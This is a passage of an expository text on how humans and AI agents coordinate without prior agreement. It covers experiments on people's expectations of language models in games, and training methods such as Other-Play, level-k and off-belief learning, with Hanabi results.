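Most people have no settled idea of how a machine reasons. To find out what they assume, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play the guessing game for a £3 prize, first in groups of three students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude.

The average guess fell from 29 against students to 23 against the models, and the share of students who guessed zero, the equilibrium, rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the eleven who guessed zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. In level-k terms, these students expected more steps of reasoning from the machines than from other students.

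The students were wrong about these machines. ChatGPT and Claude, in versions already old when the students played in April 2024, both guessed 50. The mistake did not hurt the students, because any guess below 50 would have beaten two guesses of 50. In a coordination game, a mistaken belief about the machine can keep the two sides from meeting.

The difference in average guesses is also less certain than it looks. Everybody played against students first, so some may have guessed lower against the models only because they had practised. Without the session in which students played this version of the game first, the gap shrank from 6 points to 4 and was no longer statistically significant. The game is competitive, and Barak and Costa-Gomes leave coordination games to future research. Even if people do expect machines to reason through more steps, the earlier argument suggests that this will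 seldom change which door they choose when both sides want the same thing and every level above 0 picks the same door. It could matter when each side prefers a different door, since the choice can then alternate from one level to the next.

### Whether people treat a machine as a teammate

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared people's expectation that a machine would cooperate with their willingness to cooperate with it, in nine experiments with people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Each person played once, with either an anonymous human or an AI agent. In the main experiments, participants read that developers were building the agent to reason similarly to humans, and its choices copied those that people had made in the same game.

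One game was a Stag Hunt with a prize of 100 and a safe payoff of 50. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 each or let the second player choose between 70 each and taking 100 alone. In Chicken, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting against a cooperative partner, but in Chicken mutual defection is the worst result for both. In the last decision of the Reciprocity game, a player whose partner has just taken a risk for them can split the prize or keep all of it. The table shows how often people cooperated.

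| Decision | Does it pay to let down a cooperative partner? | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | No | 86% | 80% |
| Trust, first player | No | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Reciprocity, last decision | Yes | 43% | 22% |

People cooperated significantly less with the AI than with humans in every decision where they could gain by letting their partner down, and about equally where they could not. They expected no less cooperation from the AI. In the Stag Hunt, for example, 78 per cent expected a human partner to cooperate and 79 per cent expected the AI to. They also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI in the Reciprocity game. In four further experiments with other descriptions of the agent, people again exploited it in the Trust game, but the effect was weaker in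 Chicken, which Karpus and colleagues partly attribute to greater caution during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The Stag Hunt is the closest of these games to the parcel handover, and its result is encouraging for a designer. But people who cooperated with the AI were more likely to give selfish reasons, while those who cooperated with a human were more likely to mention mutual benefit. If these reports are accurate, some people may team-reason with a person but only best-respond to a machine. This makes no difference in the Stag Hunt, because anyone who thinks the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to take the risk should take it too. It would often change which door they chose in the three-door building, but Karpus and colleagues did not include a game of that kind.

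It is also unclear whether people see a machine as part of their own group. Earlier research found that people cooperate less with members of other groups because they expect less cooperation from them. Karpus and colleagues found no such distrust of machines, but they caution that this doesn't make machines part of the in-group. They suggest, among other things, that people see a human who cooperates as making a sacrifice that deserves one in return, and a machine as only doing what its programmers made it do. This would weaken team reasoning where it requires a sacrifice, but a handover where both sides gain by meeting requires none.

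Later evidence is less reassuring. In a large preregistered online experiment, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people coordinated less well when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. Fairness, trust, trustworthiness and cooperation fell too. In an earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), simulated earnings averaged 4.74 for decisions directed at the AI and 5.06 for those directed at people, but these averages pool all the decisions and don't show how large the loss in coordination was. People also expected less kindness from the AI, unlike the participants in Karpus and colleagues' experiments. The loss was larger among those who found the AI's decisions hard to predict, which suggests that a robot's customers will do better if its choice of door is easy to anticipate.

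How a machine plays can also affect whether people think it is human. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4 and two older models did poorly in games that require coordination. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy called Social Chain-of-Thought, which prompts the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Coordination improved significantly, and people who played with the model were more likely to think it was human. A level-k player also predicts and then responds. In a repeated game, the prediction can draw on the partner's earlier moves, but a robot at its first handover has no earlier moves to use.

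People might treat an agent as they treat other people if they mistake it for a person. Karpus and colleagues raise this possibility for agents that people meet online or over the phone, but warn that it could backfire, because people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or a machine may start to exploit humans too. This possibility does not apply to a robot waiting at a door with a parcel, because people can see that it is a machine.

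## Training agents that do not rely on shared labels

If a robot can't know which features of a building its customer will notice, one option is to build it to ignore such features. Many researchers on zero-shot coordination have taken this approach. Their agents learn by playing a game many times, and the methods differ in how they stop an agent from depending on labels that a stranger may not share.

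### Why self-play produces private conventions

These agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might observe. In self-play, one program controls both players and improves them together. If J(π¹, π²) is the average score that the policies π¹ and π² earn together, self-play looks for the pair with the highest score:

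π* = arg max J(π¹, π²).

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that in such games all optimal policies are interchangeable against an optimal opponent, so it doesn't matter which one training finds. In a coordination game, two policies can each be optimal with their own partner and still fail when paired with each other.

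Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they pull the same one and nothing otherwise. If they can't tell the levers apart, they can only choose at random, and they earn 0.1 on average. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, it is the only one that strangers can single out, and they can earn 0.9 by both choosing it. Self-play never chooses that lever, because a pair that trains together can learn to match on any lever and so settles on one of the nine that pay 1. Which one depends on the random numbers that started the training run, so two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average.

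An agent's score with its training partner does not reveal this problem. Researchers therefore measure cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. If run A produced the policies π_A¹ and π_A² for the two seats, and run B produced π_B¹ and π_B², the cross-play score is

XP(A, B) = ½ [J(π_A¹, π_B²) + J(π_B¹, π_A²)].

A self-play score far above the cross-play score means that the agents rely on conventions they formed in training.

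Agents that play well with their training partners can do very badly with new ones. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see their partner's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colour and number. Three mistakes end the game. Hu and colleagues trained twelve pairs of agents with SAD, then a leading self-play method for the game. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 in cross-play, where they played with partners they had not trained with. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

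### How Other-Play works

Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, differs from self-play only in that the agent trains with a partner that does not use the same labels.

The designer starts by listing the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling φ of the game's states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and the rewards unchanged. For rewards, this means that

R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)

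whenever the players' actions a lead from state s to state s′, and similar conditions hold for how the game moves between states and what each player observes. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, which gives 9! or 362,880 of them. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, because that would change a reward.

At the start of each training game, the program draws a symmetry at random for each agent, and the agent sees and acts in a copy of the game with those labels. One agent's lever 3 may be its partner's lever 7, and the pairing changes in the next game. The agents still learn by trial and error, but they now look for

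π* = arg max E_φ [J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy with its labels reshuffled, and E_φ is the average over all symmetries. Without φ, this is the self-play objective.

To see why Other-Play selects the 0.9 lever, let b be the probability that an agent pulls it. However the agent divides the remaining 1 − b among the other levers, the reshuffling spreads its partner's 1 − b evenly over all nine. The two agents therefore match on one of these levers with probability (1 − b)²/9, and their average score is

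0.9b² + (1 − b)²/9.

The expected score is 0.9 when b, the probability of choosing the 0.9 lever, is 1. It is 0.11 when b is 0, and any mixture scores less than 0.9. A learner could in principle get stuck at b = 0, because the score falls as b rises from 0 to about 0.11. An agent that starts by choosing at random, with b at 0.1, would do slightly better at first by choosing the 0.9 lever less often. In the experiment, however, the agents learned to choose that lever and earned 0.9 in both training and cross-play.

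Hu and colleagues also prove that reshuffling only the partner's labels gives the same average score as reshuffling each player's labels independently, because relabelling both players in the same way never changes the score. A policy's average score in training therefore equals the average score of two strangers who each learned it under their own labels. They argue from this that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too.

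In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five card colours. The table shows average scores with and without Other-Play. In the prediction task, the agent also learns to predict whether each of its own cards is safe to play or discard.

| Training method | With the training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
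| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play raised the cross-play score and barely lowered the self-play score. But it can only remove conventions that depend on the labels it reshuffles. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card. This convention treats all colours alike, so permuting them doesn't remove it.

Agents from the same laboratory may also have more in common than agents from different companies. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 22 versions of Other-Play that differed in details such as network structure and learning rate schedule. The researchers discarded 11 that played poorly even with their own training partners. In the card game Yokai, the other 11 averaged 4.89 in cross-play within one version and 4.85 across versions, so the details made no meaningful difference. This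 result is reassuring, but the study covers only one game, and the same team wrote all the versions.

### Other-Play compared with team reasoning

The lever game has the same structure as the building with two side doors worth 10 and a back door worth 9, where a team reasoner rules out plans that strangers can't follow. Other-Play rules out no plans, but the reshuffling makes such plans score as badly in training as they would between strangers. Both methods therefore choose the 0.9 lever and the back door. Level-k reasoning does not, and neither does an agent trained as a best response to a group of self-play agents. Treutlein and colleagues note that such an agent would choose at random among the levers worth 1.

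Other-Play stops resembling team reasoning when a label could help. Hu and colleagues describe their problem as a special case of Schelling's, in which the players share no features beyond the structure of the game. Suppose all ten levers have a payoff of 1 and one of them is bright red. Two team reasoners who both notice the colour pull the red lever and get 1, while an Other-Play agent whose designer treats the levers as interchangeable pulls one at random and matches them one time in ten. People are good at using such cues, as the row-of-boxes experiment showed, but an agent that ignored the contents of the four boxes would have matched its partner only a quarter of the time.

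Other-Play also assumes more about the partner than team reasoning does. Hu and colleagues say that a zero-shot agent only has to coordinate with agents that are also optimised for meeting strangers. In the three-door building, a team reasoner with enough doubt about the partner goes to a side door, but an agent trained with Other-Play always goes to the back door because its training includes no partner who reasons differently.

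Finally, Other-Play needs a single score that both players share. If a door is worth 10 to the robot's operator and 9 to the customer, the designer must decide how to combine the two numbers before training starts. Team reasoning theorists face the same question about the group payoff, and relabelling does not answer it.

### When several label-free plans are equally good

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the setting in which designers share no labels and found that Other-Play is not always the best possible rule for it. Hu and colleagues had argued informally that it was.

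In their label-free coordination problem, two designers face the same game, but each receives a copy with randomly chosen labels. Both use the same learning algorithm σ. Designer A trains a pair of policies on one copy and keeps only the policy for the first player, while designer B trains on another copy and keeps only the policy for the second player. A referee translates the two policies back into the original labels and lets them play together. The value of the algorithm is

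U(σ) = E [J(π_A¹, π_B²)],

where the average covers all the ways of labelling the copies and the randomness in training. The problem is to find the σ with the highest U(σ).

Other-Play can fail to do this when more than one policy maximises its objective. Suppose two players choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and before the second round each sees which lever the other pulled. In the first round they can only choose at random. If they don't match, they choose at random again. If they match, they can use that shared choice to coordinate in the second round, either by both repeating it or by both switching to the other lever.

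Each of these plans scores 0.5 on average, since the players average 0 in the first round and are sure of a point in the second round half the time. Reshuffling the levers doesn't favor either plan, because the new labels last for the whole game, so "repeat" and "switch" mean the same thing under any labels. But if an agent that learned to repeat meets one that learned to switch, they always miss after a match and average −0.5. If training finds each plan equally often, agents from separate runs average 0, the same as if they chose at random in both rounds.

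Adding a third lever removes the difficulty. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the players should repeat after a match, because switching would leave them two levers to choose between. After a miss, both can pull the one lever that neither has pulled. Similarly, a robot and a customer who missed each other at a building with three equally good doors could both go to the third door, provided that each found out where the other had gone.

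Treutlein and colleagues fix Other-Play by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several policies, scores them with a function that both designers share, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The function must not depend on labels, so the program rewrites every recorded game in a neutral form where the first lever a player pulls is always 0 and the next new lever is 1. "Repeat" then looks the same whichever lever the players started with. A neural network with fixed random weights converts these records into numbers, and the policy's score is their average. They prove that Other-Play with such a rule solves the label-free coordination problem. In their experiments, where designers chose from up to 32 policies, the method came close to the best possible cross-play score.

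Treutlein and colleagues are nonetheless dissatisfied with their own solution. A network with random weights might prefer "switch", and two designers will coordinate only if they have agreed on that network. Zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements, and a customer has not made one. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that some tie-breaking rules could instead be based on a bias that everyone shares, such as a preference for simplicity, which would favour "repeat".

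Sometimes no tie-breaking rule is good enough. In another of their games, one player has an extra task, which distinguishes the two players. If they fail to match in the first round, the best plan under Other-Play is for one particular player to switch levers while the other stays, but the choice of player is arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would rather have both players choose at random again, which Other-Play doesn't learn to do. The same problem could arise with a robot and a customer, since they differ in obvious ways. The robot could learn to move to another door while the customer waits, or the reverse, and the customer wouldn't know which it had learned.

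Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the problem needs to change. They propose letting designers agree on general ideas for an algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds, and they admit that the line between general ideas and these details is vague.

### Building symmetries in and learning new ones

Other-Play encourages an agent to treat symmetric situations alike but does not guarantee that it will. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build the symmetry into the agent. A policy is equivariant if relabelling what it observes relabels its action in the same way. Any neural network ψ becomes equivariant if the designer replaces it with

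S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) Σ K_g⁻¹ ψ(L_g x),

where the sum runs over a set G of |G| symmetries. For each symmetry g, the program relabels the observation x (L_g), feeds it to the network and translates the output back into the original labels (K_g⁻¹). It then averages the results.

In the lever game, if a network always pulls the same lever worth 1, averaging makes it pull all nine such levers equally often, but a network that pulls the 0.9 lever is unchanged. Averaging therefore removes an arbitrary convention without supplying a good plan. Its advantage is that designers can apply it after training. For Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues trained new agents with the relabelling and then averaged over ten colour permutations. The cross-play score was 16.08, against 15.32 for the earlier Other-Play agents, a difference within the margin of error. The share of games that ended through three mistakes fell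 more clearly, from 30.8 to 19.7 per cent.

Both methods require the designer to know the symmetries in advance. This is easy for card colours. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a test in which agents cook together in a simulated kitchen, the symmetries depend on the kitchen's layout, so there is no single list of them. The symmetries of a real building would be even harder to list.

*Expected Return Symmetries* describes a way to learn the symmetries used in Other-Play. Each designer trains several self-play policies, then searches for relabellings that turn these policies into others with the same average score. The designer then runs Other-Play with the relabellings that best preserve the score. This method counts more policies as equivalent than the strict definition of symmetry does. For example, one plan may score a point immediately and another may score it a step later. Swapping the two plans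 changes the rules of the game, so the swap isn't a symmetry in the strict sense, but the total score is the same and a partner could reasonably choose either plan.

In Hanabi, agents with learned symmetries scored 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for agents with all 120 colour permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play. The Other-Play score is lower here than in the table above because the base learning method differs from SAD. In the kitchen task, cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the agents' score with their own training partners fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank mostly because the agents became much worse with partners they knew. The method fails in the two-lever game because swapping levers can't turn "repeat" into "switch".

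A simpler approach may make the list of symmetries unnecessary. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Forkel and others trained agents with an ordinary method but an unusually large bonus for acting unpredictably, which discourages an agent from committing to one of several equally good options. When agents from training runs that differed only in random seed played Hanabi together, they reached the best cross-play score yet.

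Benintendi and colleagues address games in which nothing distinguishes the options. In one, two players have seven turns to point at cards before each privately chooses one of five, and their choices must match. Other-Play stops them from always taking the purple card but doesn't determine which card they should take. The researchers therefore let each agent see where its partner's attention is directed, and train it to attend to objects its partner will attend to next. Their agents had the highest cross-play scores in the card game and in two more complex games. A robot and a customer who can see each other across a courtyard could coordinate in a similar way, but the robot can't read the customer's attention directly and would have to infer it from their gaze or movements.

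### When the players see different versions of the task

The methods so far assume that both players know exactly what each option is worth, and that each knows that the other knows. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Each player sees the task with some random error, and the players know in common only the range of possible tasks and the typical size of the errors.

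In Anwar and colleagues' lever game, three levers have payoffs drawn at random around an average of 5, and players get a penalty of 2 if they choose different levers. Each player sees slightly wrong payoffs, so the lever that looks best to one may not look best to the other. Anwar and colleagues show that this problem reduces to the standard one if the designer treats the true task as a hidden part of the game's state and each player's version of it as a private observation, which let them train agents with Other-Play as before.

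Agents trained this way coordinated well with partners whose errors were the same size as those in training. When one player had better information than the other, the pair did only as well as if both had the worse information. Training with errors of many sizes removed this limit in a 16-round version of the game, where a well-informed player could guide the other by its own choices. It made little difference in the one-round game, where players cannot pass on information, or when only one of the two players had trained with errors of many sizes.

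These two limits matter for a parcel robot, because it meets its customer once and the customer hasn't trained for the meeting. The robot's estimates of what each door is worth to the customer will also contain errors, so if it estimates one door at 10 and another at 9.9, it shouldn't assume the customer sees the same difference.

### Language models and the pull of labels

Unlike the agents above, a language model sees the labels from the start because it reads a description of the game. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested what models do when labels and payoffs point to different options. In one game, one lever has the highest payoff, 1.01, and another is marked with a big red arrow. Other-Play and team reasoning both favour the 1.01 lever, since it is unique and best for both players. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that reliably chose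 the best-paying option in all the games of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, and the other models switched between the two, so agents built on different models often failed to coordinate.

The models also invented conventions and treated them as obvious. In another game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to tell Bob which it is. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a correct guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. Alice can instead remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees them 5 points. With no agreement about the light, removing the wall is the better plan. Gemini 3 Pro treated the light as meaning "cat" and GPT-5.2 treated it as meaning "dog", and each described its choice as natural. Some models used alphabetical order to decide, but that can depend on the language of the instructions, since *Hund* (dog) comes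 before *Katze* (cat) in German.

Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe plan. Newer and more capable models did not consistently do better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues got better results by giving the models a short written rule to avoid any action that relies on a convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one. This is close to Other-Play's principle, but written as an instruction instead of built into training. With the rule, the models consistently removed the wall. The rule was a drawback in games where players can form a convention as they go along, because the models kept choosing the safe option instead.

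### What label-free training leaves out with people

A person doesn't train with relabelled partners, so an Other-Play robot does well with people only if enough of them choose the option it has learned. Suppose n interchangeable options each pay 1, one unique option pays r, and a share s of people choose the unique option while the rest spread evenly over the others. The robot earns rs at the unique option and (1 − s)/n at any other. The unique option is therefore better when

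s > 1 / (1 + rn).

With two levers that give a reward of 1 and one that gives 0.9, at least 36 per cent of people have to choose the 0.9 lever for it to be the agent's best choice. With nine levers that give 1, as in the game of Hu and colleagues, 11 per cent is enough if everyone else splits evenly among the nine.

The table applies the same reasoning to the experiments described earlier. In all of these tasks, Other-Play leads to the 9.

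| People | Options | Share choosing the 9 | Robot's average payoff at the 9 | Robot's average payoff at a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in Trento | Two 10s and a 9 | 13.5% | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| Students in Beijing | Two 10s and a 9 | 26% | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Tax administrators in Beijing | Two 10s and a 9 | 21% | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Participants at Royal Holloway | Three 10s, a 9 and two 8s | 39% | 3.5 | 1.7 |

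An Other-Play robot would have made the wrong choice with the first three groups, even though the tasks had no useful labels for it to overlook, but the right choice at Royal Holloway. When there are more interchangeable options, people who aim for the top payoff spread out more thinly across them, so the robot needs fewer team reasoners for its choice to be right. The lever game is therefore an easier test for Other-Play than a building with only a few doors.

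Hu and colleagues tested an Other-Play agent with people in Hanabi. Twenty members of a board game club, who knew the game but were not experts, each played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, without being told anything about either. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the former and 85 per cent with the latter. On identical decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three. The self-play agent was an existing model the researchers had downloaded, so training differences other than the relabelling may explain part of the gap. Hanabi also suits the method because people have little reason to read a red hint differently from a blue one, whereas someone looking for a parcel does have a reason to treat a red door differently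 from a grey one.

A designer could recover some of the value of labels by reshuffling them less often. In the earlier case, one of the side doors is slightly wider, and each person sees it as the more noticeable with probability q. During training, the program could swap each agent's view of the side doors with probability 1 − q. Two agents would then prefer the door that looks wider to the back door once q reached about 0.95, the same threshold as for a team reasoner. A q of one half gives Other-Play, and a q of 1 gives self-play. But going to the door that looks narrower would score just as well in training, so the designer would still need a tie-breaking rule. For the agent to coordinate with people, that rule would have to come from data on which door people actually choose.

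## Training agents by levels of reasoning

Other-Play stops an agent from treating one red door as special, but the agent can still read a private meaning into what its partner does. Training with level-k reasoning is another way to prevent such private codes. It starts with a partner whose actions mean nothing and builds up the agent's understanding one step at a time. The main tests of this method used Hanabi, the card game that the board game club played with the Other-Play agent.

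### Hanabi and its hints

A Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The players try to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5, and they score a point for every card they place. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and identifies every card in the partner's hand that matches it. Discarding a card recovers a token. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the pair loses one of its three lives, and a pair that loses all three lives scores zero under the standard rules.

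*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a partner who points to a card and reveals that it is green. The player now knows the colour, whatever the partner intended. If the two have agreed to reveal colours only for cards that are ready to play, the player also knows that the card is safe to play. Hu and colleagues call the colour grounded information, while the inference that the card is safe to play depends on a convention that a stranger may not share. Similarly, a customer who waves from the north door shows the robot where they are, but the wave could mean "come here" or "wait there, I'm coming to you".

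### Level-k as a training method

In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) start with a level-0 agent that chooses at random among the legal moves, so its hints reveal almost nothing beyond their literal content. They then train agents at levels 1 to 5, each to score as well as it can with the agent one level below.

At first they trained the levels one after another, for 24 hours each. The level-5 agent averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other training runs, because it had adapted to the habits of one fixed partner. It lost all three lives in 0.4 per cent of games with that partner and in about 20 per cent of games with the others, although the second figure varied widely between runs.

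Cui and colleagues then trained all five levels at once for 24 hours, with each agent regularly fetching an updated copy of the level below. The level-5 agent averaged 23.47 with its own level-4 partner and 23.16 with those from other runs. The scores probably improved because every agent plays almost at random early in training and more predictably later, so the level above trains with partners that behave in many different ways and cannot build a code on habits that keep changing. In a test of this explanation, a model that guessed hidden cards from a level-1 agent's play did worse when it learned from ten snapshots taken during the agent's training than when it learned from the finished agent alone.

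The last step is to train one more agent to do well with the whole set. The share of its partners who are j levels below the top is

e^(−1) / j!

so 37 per cent come from level 5, 37 per cent from level 4, 18 per cent from level 3, and few from below that. This agent averaged 23.29 in cross-play.

The cognitive hierarchy weights partners the opposite way, with most at low levels. Cui and colleagues also trained a cognitive hierarchy, and its level-5 agent did slightly worse, scoring 21.42 in cross-play. They suggest that an agent whose partners play badly learns that hints are unreliable and stops giving them.

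They also paired their agents with Clone Bot, a model trained to copy people's moves in 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. The final agent averaged 16.59 points with it, compared with 13.03 for the level-5 agent from one-at-a-time training and 8.55 for an Other-Play agent. But a poor score with Clone Bot does not always mean a poor score with people. An earlier Other-Play agent scored much higher than 8.55 with the board game club.

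### Reading the past literally but planning with a competent partner

The lowest levels in this method play very badly. Level-1 agents averaged only 4.55 in cross-play because they never learn plans that need their partner's help. They take hints literally, which is sensible with a stranger, but they also expect their partner to move at random for the rest of the game.

Hu and colleagues show the problem in the cat-and-dog game, where Bob guesses which animal is behind a barrier and the pair wins or loses 10 points. Alice can signal with a light or give up 5 points to remove the barrier. Either player can also quit, Alice for 1 point and Bob for half a point. If Bob chooses at random, the pair earns 0.17 points on average, so a level-1 Alice quits. In their experiments with a cognitive hierarchy, agents at higher levels went straight to a private code for the light, which scored either +10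 or −10 with agents from other runs.

Level-k reasoning can in principle lead Alice to the better plan. A level-2 Alice who was certain of meeting a level-1 Bob would remove the barrier, because that Bob guesses correctly once he sees the animal. But if she thought there was an even chance that Bob would act at random, the plan would earn her only about 0.1 on average, and she would quit.

Off-belief learning avoids the problem by separating the past from the future. The agent interprets everything that has happened as if all players had followed a fixed base policy, π₀, but expects everybody to follow the policy it is learning, π₁, from now on. The value of a situation is then

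V(τⁱ) = E [V^π₁(τ)], with τ drawn from B_π₀(τⁱ).

Here τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, and τ is a full history of the game, including the cards player i can't see. B_π₀(τⁱ) gives the probability of each possible history if everybody had followed π₀ so far, and V^π₁(τ) is the average score from that point on if everybody follows π₁. In Hanabi, an agent with a random π₀ works out which cards it may be holding as if the hints had come from a random player, then plans as if its partner will play as sensibly as it does. In the cat-and-dog game, the level-1 agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points with partners from any training run.

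The method produces only one policy for each base policy π₀. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's expected score and T is a small constant, so equally good actions are equally likely. Its beliefs about the past depend only on π₀, not on its own policy, so one can calculate its policy backwards from the last move, with only one solution at each step. In Hanabi, the level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. They knew both the colour and the number of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played.

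The designer trains level 2 using level 1 as the base policy, and trains each higher level on the one below it in the same way. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts and makes sensible moves, so if the partner passes up a move that looked good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it.

The table shows average scores for both methods. For level-k, the figures are from the version that trains all levels at once.

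| Level | Level-k, cross-play | Level-k, with Clone Bot | Off-belief learning, cross-play | Off-belief learning, with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.55 | 3.70 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 15.67 | 9.95 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 20.67 | 13.38 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 21.05 | 14.09 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| 5 | 22.14 | 15.86 | – | – |
| Final best response | 23.29 | 16.59 | – | – |

Off-belief learning gets good results from a single level, while level-k training needs several. Cui and colleagues measured a score of 16.00 with Clone Bot for the level-4 off-belief agent, instead of 16.76, so the best agents from the two methods are too close to rank with that partner. Unlike level-k training, off-belief learning needs a simulator that the program can set to any imagined state. Such a simulator is easy to write for a card game but much harder for a building and its customers.

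### Measuring how much players read into hints

Agents at higher levels should rely more on what a hint implies. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measure this by comparing how often players fail with how often they would fail if hints carried only their literal content. Suppose hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5, and the next cards needed are the red 2 and the blue 4. If eight unseen cards match the description and three of them fit, the literal chance of failure is 5/8. For N plays, the convention gap is

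gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

where pᵢ is the literal chance that play i fails, and yᵢ is 1 if it does fail and 0 if it doesn't.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what they have heard and seen, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. A positive gap therefore suggests that the partner's choices revealed something more. But a partner who tends to point to playable cards also produces a positive gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the two share a convention.

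*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) puts people and off-belief agents on this scale. The human data come from 425 two-player games on hanab.live. The agents played with copies of themselves, and they include a level 5 agent that Hu and colleagues trained but did not report on.

| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
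|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Higher-level agents take more risks on a literal reading but fail less often than level 1 agents. The gap between risk and failure was larger for people than for agents at any level, but people were not better players, averaging 18.5 points per game against 24.2 for level 5 agents.

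Most of the level-5 gap comes from the rule of playing a card as soon as the partner reveals its colour. Level-5 agents made 40 per cent of their plays this way. These plays had a literal chance of failure of 41.1 per cent, but only 0.8 per cent failed. People used the same rule almost equally well, with a gap of 40.9 points compared with 40.3 for the agents.

Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into 21 kinds of situation. In 11 of them, the human gap was larger than the gap at every level. In the other ten, where people and agents seem to share conventions, the human gap differed from the level-1 gap by 15.9 points on average and from the level-2 gap by 4.1 points. Level 5 was closer by 2.4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval −0.6 to 3.5 points). Most of the resemblance to people is already there at level 2, though the data don't show that levels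 2 and 5 are equally close.

### Hints that no level learns to use

People differ most from the agents when a hint about one card is meant to make the partner play another. Hanabi players call one such move a finesse. For example, if a player points to a red 3 when the red stack has reached only 1, the partner may conclude that they hold the missing red 2 in an agreed position, and play it without a hint about that card.

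The data include 193 occasions when people played a card that no hint had touched, straight after a colour hint about another card. The literal chance of failure was 69.6 per cent, but only 5.7 per cent of the plays failed, a gap of 63.9 points. Level-5 agents rarely made such plays, and their gap was 6.1 points.

Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning cannot easily produce this kind of hint. The agent at each level interprets hints as if the agent one level below had given them. If the level 1 agent never points to one card to mean another, the level 2 agent has no reason to interpret a hint that way, and neither do agents at higher levels. Adding levels refines conventions that develop from literal hints but may never produce a convention that develops from something else.

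### The players had learned conventions beforehand

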